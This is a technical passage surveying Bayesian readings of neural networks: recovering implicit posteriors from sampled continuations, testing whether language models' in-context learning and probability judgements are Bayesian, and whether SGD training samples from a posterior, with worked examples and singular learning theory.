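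Zednik and Jäkel defend the pragmatic view that a Bayesian model is useful because it suggests procedures to test. Infinitely many procedures could compute any given function, but statisticians and computer scientists have studied only a few ways of approximating a posterior. Researchers on categorisation took their candidates from these, including Gibbs sampling and the particle filter. The same idea can change how scientists interpret brain activity. Neurons are active even when the senses receive no input. Fiser and colleagues suggested that this activity, which many researchers have treated as noise, might be samples from the prior, since a posterior with no evidence is just the prior.

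The claim that people sample fits the pragmatic view better than the other two. A realist would expect a probability for every hypothesis to be represented, and a single-particle filter doesn't do that. But the filter does specify steps that a person might or might not follow, whereas an instrumentalist would leave the steps open. The pragmatic view justifies only testing early whether people sample, because the short list contains the methods that engineers found useful, and people may use a method that no engineer has needed.

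## Reading a model's sampled outputs as draws from a posterior

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even though its network usually computes the same next-token probabilities each time it is given the same text. A separate program, the sampler, picks a token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the network's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

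A sampled token is a draw from the network's forecast. If the forecast is ideal, the token is drawn from the posterior predictive distribution, not from the posterior itself. After 5 ones in 32 draws from the urn, for example, an ideal forecaster should produce a one with probability 0.176. An investigator can learn almost nothing from a single token about which urns are plausible under the model, but can learn much more from a long continuation if the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability.

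### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability. Draws from an urn with replacement are exchangeable, but the words of a sentence are not.

The urn's draws are exchangeable under the forecast (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The sequence 1, 0, 0 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the sequence 0, 0, 1 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. A predictor that always gave a 75% chance to a repeat of the last draw would not be exchangeable. It would give 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32, but 1, 0, 1 a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32.

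Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if it came from a process that first picks a hidden distribution at random, such as an urn's proportion of ones, and then draws every item independently from it. The probabilities used to pick the distribution act as a prior. Any predictor whose forecasts are exchangeable therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior.

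The theorem applies even if nothing inside the predictor represents a prior. For example, a program that computes the urn forecast from two counts still has an implicit uniform prior. A posterior recovered from its forecasts therefore describes the function the program computes, not the procedure it uses.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses de Finetti's theorem to recover the implicit prior and posterior of a trained network. The method, called predictive Monte Carlo, comes from Bayesian statistics.

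1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 flips.
2. Sample the next flip from the network's forecast, add it to the sequence, and repeat several hundred times.
3. Compute a summary of the completed sequence, in this case the share of ones.
4. Return to the original prompt and repeat the process many times.

Each summary counts as one draw from the network's posterior given the prompt. Starting from an empty prompt gives draws from its prior.

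The method works because the network's forecast responds to the flips that the sampler adds. After 5 ones in 32 flips, an ideal predictor gives the next flip a 6/34 chance of being a one, or 0.176. If the sampler adds a one, the forecast rises to 7/35, or 0.200, and if it adds a zero, the forecast falls to 6/35, or 0.171. The first few sampled flips therefore move each continuation towards a higher or lower share of ones, and the share eventually settles. Under exchangeability, the settled shares across continuations follow the posterior.

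Suppose another network started with the same forecast of 0.176 but never changed it as the sampler added flips. After 450 more flips, its shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.017, compared with 0.062 for the ideal predictor. The narrower spread would show that this network treats the coin's bias as already known, which its first forecast could not show.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on flips of coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. They gave it a prompt with 5 ones in 32 flips, generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each, and took the share of ones in each sequence. The exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. An ideal predictor's shares have a slightly lower standard deviation, 0.062, because the continuations are finite. The network's shares closely matched the exact posterior, and with an empty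 prompt they closely matched the uniform prior.

### Different posteriors with the same prediction

Predictive Monte Carlo can separate networks that a comparison of single forecasts would treat as identical. Suppose one predictor assigns probability 1 to an urn containing half ones and half zeros, and another assigns equal probability to the urn containing only ones or only zeros. Both forecast a 0.5 probability of a one on the first draw. If that draw is a one, the first predictor still forecasts 0.5 for the next draw, while the second forecasts 1. Continuations sampled before any draw would therefore all have about half ones under the first predictor, while each continuation under the second would be all ones or all zeros.

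Aswadi and colleagues consider a linear regression with two unknown coefficients. The only data point has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 1, so the coefficients probably add up to about 1. A bell-shaped prior gives a posterior with one peak, where both coefficients are 0.5. Another prior, which favours coefficients close to zero, gives a posterior with a different shape but the same average.

If the next inputs are 1 and −1, the target is the first hidden number minus the second. The forecast has a single peak at 0 under the bell-shaped prior. Under the other prior it has two peaks, one on each side of 0, because one hidden number is probably much larger in magnitude than the other, and it could be either one. The average is 0 in both cases, so an investigator who compared only average predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did in their regression experiments, could not tell the two posteriors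 apart.

The full forecast would distinguish them in this case, but not in the urn example, where the forecast for a single draw depends only on the average proportion of ones. An investigator would need forecasts for longer sequences, and continuations are a practical way to get them.

### Three task families and an unexplained mismatch

Aswadi and colleagues also applied the method to three families of tasks that earlier researchers had used to study in-context learning.

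| Task family | The hidden task | The summary of each completed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The proportions of 12 types of ball | How often each type appears |
| Linear regression | Eight hidden numbers | The numbers that best fit the examples |
| Markov chains | The probability of moving from each of 10 states to each of the others, or staying put | How often each state follows each other state |

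Markov chains are not exchangeable, since each state depends on the one before. They have the weaker property that two sequences are equally probable if they have the same first state and the same number of each kind of transition. Diaconis and Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for sequences with this property, as long as every state keeps recurring.

For each family, the researchers trained networks on different numbers of tasks and compared the recovered posteriors with those of the memorising and generalising predictors. With few tasks, the networks' posteriors resembled the memorising predictor's, then moved towards the generalising predictor's as the number of tasks grew. Transient generalisation occurred in all three families. For urns, with prompts of 16 draws, the shift towards generalising appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the networks' forecasts.

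The method worked less well for regression when there were only eight training tasks. The recovered prior matched those eight tasks, and after a prompt from one of them, the recovered posterior closely matched the memorising predictor's. But after a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's.

Either the network really does something different on unfamiliar prompts, or its forecasts aren't close enough to exchangeable for its continuations to count as draws from a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which. They did not check whether the networks met the method's conditions, and they know of no practical way to do so. A match between the samples and a known posterior is good evidence that the method worked. Without a match, investigators have no such check in the cases where they would most want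 to know the network's posterior.

### The martingale test

Large language models are not trained on exchangeable data such as draws from an urn, so there is less reason to assume that their forecasts are exchangeable. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Under this property, the model's forecast for a later item, averaged over its own continuations, should equal its forecast for the next item.

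The ideal urn predictor has this property. After 5 ones in 32 draws, an added draw raises its forecast to 7/35 with probability 6/34 and lowers it to 6/35 with probability 28/34. The average is

6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 210/1190 = 6/34

The model's own output contains no new evidence about the urn, so adding it shouldn't change the forecast on average. Falck and colleagues call such a change an introspective hallucination. In their example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the predicted outcome can depend on which patient it fills in first.

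The experiments used three kinds of artificial data: strings of zeros and ones, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts stating whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One check tested whether the average of the generated items drifted. Another tested whether each item had the same statistical relationship with the next item as with later ones, as it should if order doesn't matter. Each check compared the results with the range of variation a Bayesian model would produce by chance.

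In the experiment with zeros and ones, the prompt contained 50 items. With 25-item continuations, most results fell within the expected range, although GPT-4 was outside it in some conditions. There were more violations with 100-item continuations. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main condition, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data.

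Falck and colleagues also measured how much the continuations varied as the prompt grew. More data should reduce a Bayesian model's uncertainty at a known rate. The uncertainty fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral were closer to the expected rate. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of the evidence. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of straying from the task, perhaps by starting to write something else, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this argument too, so they rely mainly on short continuations and remove outliers. The bell-curve and patient failures are harder to dismiss because those continuations were only half as long as the prompt.

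Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also be partly responsible. The researchers suggest it could explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had both been through it, did worse than GPT-3 on zeros and ones.

### How much a failed test matters

Transformers can be expected to violate exchangeability because they use a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the resulting dependence on position as a clear violation of exchangeability, which de Finetti's theorem requires. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on coin flips with and without positional encodings. The order of the flips had a small effect on the forecast with each of four common encodings, and no effect without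 one.

Chlon and colleagues accept that the martingale results rule out an exact Bayesian predictor, but argue that researchers should also measure how much the violations worsen predictions. Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.4 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 when they come in another. The average of the two forecasts matches the ideal, but either forecast alone has an expected loss about 0.03 bits higher. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average loss from using a single order always equals the loss of the averaged forecast plus an extra loss caused by sensitivity to order.

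The test used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. After 256 zeros and ones, the smaller model's loss was 0.020 bits above the ideal predictor's, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits above. These small gaps are not strong evidence that the models are Bayesian, because with 256 examples almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast. After four examples from a sequence with four possible symbols, the models were much closer to a Bayesian predictor than to one that simply used the observed frequencies. But they were about as close to a rule that adds one to each count, which is equivalent to Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior. The comparison therefore rules out a poor non-Bayesian method but gives little evidence about which prior fits best.

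The reply is convincing for predicting the next item, but it is less helpful for reading continuations as draws from a posterior, because errors add up. A gap of 0.02 bits per item from the ideal predictor would come to 9 bits over 450 items, enough for the continuations as a whole to differ greatly from the ideal predictor's. Chlon and colleagues themselves say that their experiments aren't evidence that transformers literally sample from posteriors.

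There is some evidence that predictive Monte Carlo can work even when a model fails the martingale test. Aswadi and colleagues review work on TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables of data. TabPFN fails the test and also violates a weaker condition that would be enough to justify the method. But one team found that its continuations produced stable posteriors, whose intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The known conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary. Whether the method works on large language models is an open question. Testing it would take a lot of computation, because the sampler has to generate each item before the network can forecast the next.

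### GPT-4's probability judgements

Another approach is to ask a language model for a probability directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and the rest were mostly political or economic. They asked about each event and various combinations in separate prompts, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. For example, these two expressions should both be zero:

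P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*)

P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*)

In experiments with people, expressions with two positive and two negative terms average close to zero. Expressions with one extra positive term come out too high, and those with two extra positive terms come out too high by about twice as much. All four language models had the same pattern of errors, with smaller errors in the larger models.

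The researchers also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so variance plotted against average forms an upside-down U. People's repeated judgements follow the same curve.

To explain both patterns in people, psychologists had proposed the Bayesian sampler. In this model, a person imagines the situation *N* times and counts the number of times, *S*, that the event happens. The person then combines this count with a prior centred on 0.5, whose strength is *b*, and answers

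(*S* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*)

With *b* = 1, this is the urn forecast applied to imagined draws. The prior pulls answers towards 0.5, which is sensible when there are few samples. If *p* is the underlying probability of the event, the average answer is (*Np* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*), and the standard deviation is √(*Np*(1 − *p*))/(*N* + 2*b*).

Suppose *N* = 10 and *b* = 1. When *p* is 0.1, the average answer is 2/12, or 0.17, and the standard deviation is √0.9/12, or 0.08. When *p* is 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √2.5/12, or 0.13. The larger spread near 0.5 produces the upside-down U. The formula also explains the inconsistent answers, because the prior adds *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), which is 1/12 or 0.083, to every average. These additions cancel in the first expression above, but one remains in the second, so the second should average 0.083 instead of zero.

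Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival model fits the language models' answers about as well. The rival model has no prior, but random noise sometimes corrupts its samples. If each imagined outcome has a 1 in 12 chance of being recorded wrongly, the average answer is *p* × 11/12 + (1 − *p*) × 1/12. This equals (10*p* + 1)/12, which is also the Bayesian sampler's average.

They prefer the Bayesian sampler for a theoretical reason. If the tokens in a prompt are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem lets next-token prediction be written as inference about a hidden quantity, which they take to be the probability of the event. They admit in a footnote that tokens may not be exchangeable, but suggest that the assumption may still be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. The martingale results make this argument a weak basis for choosing between the two models, since language models can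 violate exchangeability even on strings of zeros and ones.

### Other explanations of the upside-down U

One might also expect this curve from ordinary token sampling. Probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, so if answers average 0.02, none can be far below the average and only a few can be far above it. The variance of answers with average *m* can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), and this limit is itself an upside-down U when plotted against *m*.

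The actual variance doesn't have to follow the same shape as the limit, but it would under a simple assumption. Suppose a network has one best estimate and spreads its probability over nearby numbers, with a width on the log-odds scale that is the same for every estimate. The log-odds of *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a step of a given size covers a smaller range of probabilities near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A width of 0.53 on this scale would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13 around an estimate of 0.5, but only about 0.05 around 0.1. Sampling would then produce the upside-down U even if the network hadn't imagined anything.

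The effect of temperature also suggests that some of the variation comes from token sampling. Zhu and Griffiths report that lowering the temperature tends to move the curve down and outwards. In the Bayesian sampler, the curve moves down when *N*, the number of cases the person has imagined, increases. But changing the temperature doesn't change the network, so at least some of what looks like a larger internal sample must come from the temperature setting.

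A network also has no source of randomness during a normal pass, so it can't draw ten random samples before it answers. It could still compute the distribution of answers that such a sampler would give, perhaps because it learned from text by people who make judgements this way. The formula would then describe the network's outputs but not how it computes them.

A more demanding test would check whether the same *N* and *b* explain all the results. With *N* = 10 and *b* = 1, the lowest possible answer is 1/12, which is also the error predicted by the second expression. A model that had this error but often answered 0.02 would not fit, even if its curve had the right shape.

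Conversely, a model's answers can vary less than its uncertainty would suggest. Cui and Yu (2025) found in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that under some conditions language models give almost the same answer every time, even at a temperature above zero. This answer can be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. For 5 ones in 32 draws, the model would then answer 0.16 each time, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.064.

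This undermines the use of iterated learning to discover a model's prior. Ku and colleagues describe work that uses this method, in which each answer helps determine the data in the next prompt. If every answer is a draw from the posterior, the sequence of answers eventually follows the prior, as in Gibbs sampling. If the model instead gives the maximum likelihood estimate, it doesn't use a prior, so the sequence can't be expected to reveal one.

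A network may have consistent probability estimates even when its answers are inconsistent. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that coherent probabilities can be extracted from a model's internal representations even when its written answers are incoherent. However, the extraction method imposes the rules of probability, so it produces some of that coherence itself.

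### Tests on current models

Newer models are much more consistent than GPT-4. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder problem that requires inferring something the prompt doesn't state. For example, a model might read a news source's record and estimate the probability that a new claim is true. In separate prompts, it estimates the probability that the source is careful, the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careless. The model's direct estimate should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful and that it is careless.

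GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistencies caused by the wording from those that persisted across wordings. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial persistent inconsistencies. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but most of its inconsistency seemed to come from the wording, so averaging several answers should help GLM more than Gemini.

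The direction of the gap varied between questions, which is compatible with the Bayesian sampler. Suppose the source has an 80% chance of being careful, and the claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. With *N* = 10 and *b* = 1, the average direct answer would be 0.75, but the average calculated from the other answers would be 0.73. If the 0.9 and 0.4 were swapped, the direct average would be 0.50 and the calculated one 0.52.

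Two other results fit the sampler less well. First, the gaps almost disappeared when the prompt stated all the numbers in the artificial problems, but a sampler with a fixed *N* and *b* would have pulled those answers towards 0.5 too. The models probably did the arithmetic instead. Second, if the models used their written reasoning to collect samples, longer reasoning should have made their answers more consistent. Potash compared different wordings of the same question and found no such relationship, and the two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens.

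Consistent answers can still be uninformative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that in a problem with three possible labels, a system could satisfy every identity the study tests by answering 1/3 for each label and 2/3 for its negation, without looking at the question. Potash therefore measured accuracy separately and found that within every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors. This makes the gap useful for spotting unreliable answers, whether or not they come from a posterior.

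## Reading training itself as sampling from a posterior

A network that forecasts draws from an urn may have an implicit posterior over urns. Some researchers also use Bayes' rule to explain why training produced that network rather than another. The hypotheses are then the functions the network could have learned, and the evidence is the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues' account of training is a version with only two hypotheses, a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Such accounts describe training rather than the finished network's behaviour, so training could resemble Bayesian inference and still produce a network whose forecasts are far from Bayesian.

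### The prior comes from random weights

A network with random weights computes some function, and some functions come up more often than others. A simple example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. With probability 1/4 both weights are negative, and the unit always outputs 0. With probability 1/4 both are positive, and it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. If the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is positive and which is larger in absolute value, which gives four more functions with probability 1/8 each. No choice of weights gives any of the other ten functions of two inputs.

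*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the same exercise for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and 100 million random draws of the weights. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice. The networks instead favoured simple functions, though less strongly when the weights came from a much wider bell curve.

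Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use these frequencies as a prior. P(*f*) is the probability that random weights give the function *f*. The training data *S* then rule out every function that gets a training example wrong. The likelihood is 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest, so for a function that fits,

P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*)

where P(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit.

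Suppose only three functions fit the data, with priors of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0001. These sum to P(*S*) = 0.0501, so the posteriors are about 0.80, 0.20 and 0.002. The first function is four times as probable as the second, just as it was before training. Adding a training example that only the first gets wrong would raise the second's posterior to 0.99.

One way to sample from this posterior is to draw random weights until a draw fits all the data, which researchers call guess and check. In this example, about one draw in 20 would fit, but the method is impractical for a real network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Developers therefore use gradient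 descent, and it's an open question whether it finds each function about as often as guess and check would.

### Stochastic gradient descent as a sampler

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. The learning rate sets how far the weights then move. Because the estimates are noisy, weights trained with a constant learning rate approach a minimum of the loss and then keep bouncing around it, so SGD is a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how to make the distribution of the bouncing weights match a posterior.

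The analysis relies on four assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant throughout the region where the weights fluctuate, the steps are small enough to treat the movement as continuous, and the loss is quadratic near the minimum.

With one weight *w*, the loss is then ½*aw*², where *a* is the curvature. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *B* the batch size, *ε* the learning rate and *c* the variance of the slope from one example to another. Each step pulls the weight towards the minimum, which reduces its variance *v* by about 2*εav*, and adds noise with a variance of *ε*²*c*/*B*. The two balance when

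*v* = *εc* / (2*aB*)

The posterior variance is 1/(*Na*), so the two variances match if the learning rate is *ε* = 2*B*/(*Nc*). For 10,000 examples, batches of 32 and a *c* of 4, this gives a learning rate of 0.0016. Doubling that rate would make the variance of the training iterates twice the posterior variance.

One learning rate usually can't suit every weight. If two weights have noise variances of 4 and 1 and don't interact, the best single rate gives the first 1.6 times the correct variance and the second 0.4 times. Mandt and colleagues prove that adjusting the step for the noise in each direction makes the samples exact if the four assumptions hold.

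This result applies to a specially tuned version of SGD near one minimum. It doesn't predict which minimum the weights will reach, and Mandt and colleagues say their assumptions often fail early in training. Developers also commonly lower the learning rate as training goes on, which stops the bouncing.

The noise in real networks is also less convenient, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), because it varies with direction and with the current weights, and may include occasional very large jumps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) conclude in *Almost Bayesian* that, with reasonable settings, SGD's long-run distribution near a solution is effectively a tempered posterior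 (one raised to some power), corrected for which regions the weights can reach. That correction departs from Bayes' rule, which takes no account of whether training can reach a hypothesis.

A programmer can also deliberately add noise of the right size. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, samples from the posterior in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose note that it would take unrealistically long. Letting the noise shrink to zero does not always recover ordinary training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. If the loss has two valleys, any noise eventually moves the weights between them, but without noise they stay in the valley where they started.

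### Counting the functions that training finds

To test the idea, Mingard and colleagues' main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network got every training image right. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images, and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns of labels as one function.

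To estimate the posterior, they used the fact that the outputs of a random network with infinitely wide layers follow a Gaussian process. They conditioned this distribution on the training data, treating the labels as numerical targets, and drew a million functions from it.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the draws from the posterior. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the networks and 90% of the draws, and the probabilities that the two methods gave each of these functions typically differed by a factor of less than ten. That is close when the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but a function with a posterior probability of 5% could still turn up in only 1% of training runs.

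The researchers also tested convolutional networks (a type designed for images) on pictures of clothing, a text-processing network on film reviews, and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. The probabilities were again correlated, though generally less tightly where estimating the posterior required a further approximation.

These experiments compare actual training with an approximate ideal posterior, so they test the claim directly. But they are coarse, because they treat two networks as the same function if they label 100 test images identically, even if they disagree on every other image. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

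The agreement also broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The average error on new images was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks.

The bouncing that Mandt and colleagues describe can't explain the agreement, since these networks stopped training as soon as they fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues suggest that functions that take up far more of the space of weights are also much easier for training to find. If one function has a prior a billion times another's, a somewhat biased search will still find the first more often, but it may not if the priors differ only by a factor of two. This would also explain the result with random labels, which made the posterior much less lopsided.

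### Comparing training with a more exact sampler

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of networks of ordinary width. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface and computes the slope from all the training data at every step. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they ran it on 512 specialised chips. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training and produced 720 draws, whose predictions they averaged.

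| | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Same top answer as the posterior average | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 89.6% | 94.0% (one run against the other two) | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |

The 85.5% is weak evidence against the claim that SGD samples from the posterior, because a single draw from a posterior need not match the average of all the draws. In the example with three functions, even a perfect sampler would pick one of the two less probable functions 20% of the time.

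The average of 50 networks is a fairer comparison, but its result on corrupted photographs is hard to reconcile with the idea that training samples from the posterior. If those networks were draws from the same posterior, their average should approximate the posterior average, with some random error. Instead, it did better by six percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues also report that individual posterior draws performed worse than individual SGD networks under many kinds of noise. Training and posterior sampling therefore tend to produce functions that behave differently on unusual images, even though they mostly agree on ordinary ones.

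The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because they use different posteriors. Izmailov and colleagues chose a Gaussian prior over the weights, and their likelihood penalises unconfident answers instead of ruling functions out. They also can't be sure their sampler converged. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between runs.

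### What the optimiser adds

The posterior doesn't depend on how the solution is found, so any effect of the search method counts against a purely Bayesian explanation. For example, when Mingard and colleagues trained their digit network with Adam, a common variant of SGD, its average error was 1.1% with batches of 32 and 2.7% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for the larger batches to 2.1%. They regard such effects as second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all, but a developer may care a great deal about the difference between 1% and 3%.

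*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares SGD with guess and check, which draws networks at random, on small problems. Making the networks wider helped those trained with SGD but made little difference to the randomly drawn ones, so the benefit came from SGD. Making them deeper hurt both, so that effect came from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that most weight settings that fit the data generalise badly when the network is wide enough relative to its depth, so gradient descent is necessary in that case.

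*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile some of these results. It reports that the optimiser's bias dominates when there is little training data, and that the architecture's bias becomes important as the amount of data grows. Mingard and colleagues similarly found a closer match with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

The optimiser can affect what a network learns without noticeably changing its accuracy. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes financial forecasting models that learned different functions depending on the optimiser, even though their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that developers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it favours, as they already do with architectures.

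Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They defend a weaker claim, that training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to its prior probability, whatever it does inside the region. This seems to be the strongest claim the evidence could support, and the experiments on width suggest that even this is sometimes wrong.

### Singular learning theory

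Some changes to a neural network's weights leave its function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Standard statistical theory assumes that no such changes exist near the best solution. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends the theory of Bayesian inference to cases where they do.

Its central quantity, the learning coefficient *λ*, describes how much room there is around a solution. Let *V*(*δ*) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *δ* of the minimum. For small *δ*, *V*(*δ*) is roughly proportional to *δ*^*λ*. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc with area *πδ*, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is *w*₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √*δ*, so *λ* is ½. Reducing *δ* by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area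 by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10.

With *n* training examples, the posterior falls off quickly once the average loss is more than about 1/*n* above the minimum. A region around a solution with loss *L* therefore has a posterior probability roughly proportional to

e^(−*nL*) · *n*^(−*λ*)

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.31 and a *λ* of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.30 and a *λ* of 20. With *n* examples, the log odds in favour of the complex one are 0.01*n* − 10 ln *n*. This is −59 with 1,000 examples and +8 with 10,000, so the posterior switches from the simple solution to the complex one as the data grow.

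That switch happens in an ideal posterior, whereas a network in training usually has a fixed set of data, and its weights move because of the optimiser. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) distinguishes the two kinds of change and looks for a match between them. In one small network, every sudden change the researchers saw during training went to a solution with a lower loss and a higher *λ*, as the formula would predict for growing data. This is suggestive, but the formula is reliable only for large *n* and leaves out constants that can matter. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a possible reason for a match by showing that training with added noise tends to drift towards solutions with more room around them. The proof doesn't cover the many networks whose units have a sharp corner in their response.

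Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned *λ* into a measure of complexity for a particular trained network. To estimate it, an investigator starts at the trained weights, runs Langevin dynamics with an extra pull back towards them, and computes

*λ* ≈ *nβ* · (average loss of the draws − loss at the trained weights)

where *nβ* controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. If *nβ* is 100 and the average loss rises by 0.05, the estimate is 5. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in this estimate over the course of training go along with qualitative changes in a network's behaviour.

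The investigator does this sampling, not the training program, so a useful estimate is not evidence that training was Bayesian. The estimates are also rough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states that they are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, and that the existing theory makes assumptions that typically fail for neural networks. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the estimates for a single attention head, a small component of a transformer, come from two chains of 160 steps each. Izmailov and colleagues used about 70,000 steps per draw, but they were exploring the whole posterior, which is harder.

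### Which function, and which procedure

Mingard and colleagues' network could have labelled the test images in 10³⁰ ways, but training nearly always produced one of a few dozen labellings. On the Bayesian reading, the prior largely explains why. It is much less helpful for explaining which of several functions with similar priors the network learns, because the optimiser can determine the outcome in those cases.

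It also doesn't identify the procedure that the trained network runs. Suppose the function with a prior of 0.04 gets 0.03 of it from weights that run one procedure and 0.01 from weights that run another. The function's posterior is 0.80 however that prior is divided, so a posterior over functions can't distinguish the procedures.

A posterior over weights can distinguish between two procedures that compute the same function, and would give them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. *Patterning* (2026) makes this point with the learning coefficient, which determines the algorithm that the posterior favours when several have the same loss. But these probabilities only describe what training is likely to produce. Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, one in four trained networks with this function would run the less likely procedure. Calculating the probabilities also requires already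 knowing which weights implement which procedure.

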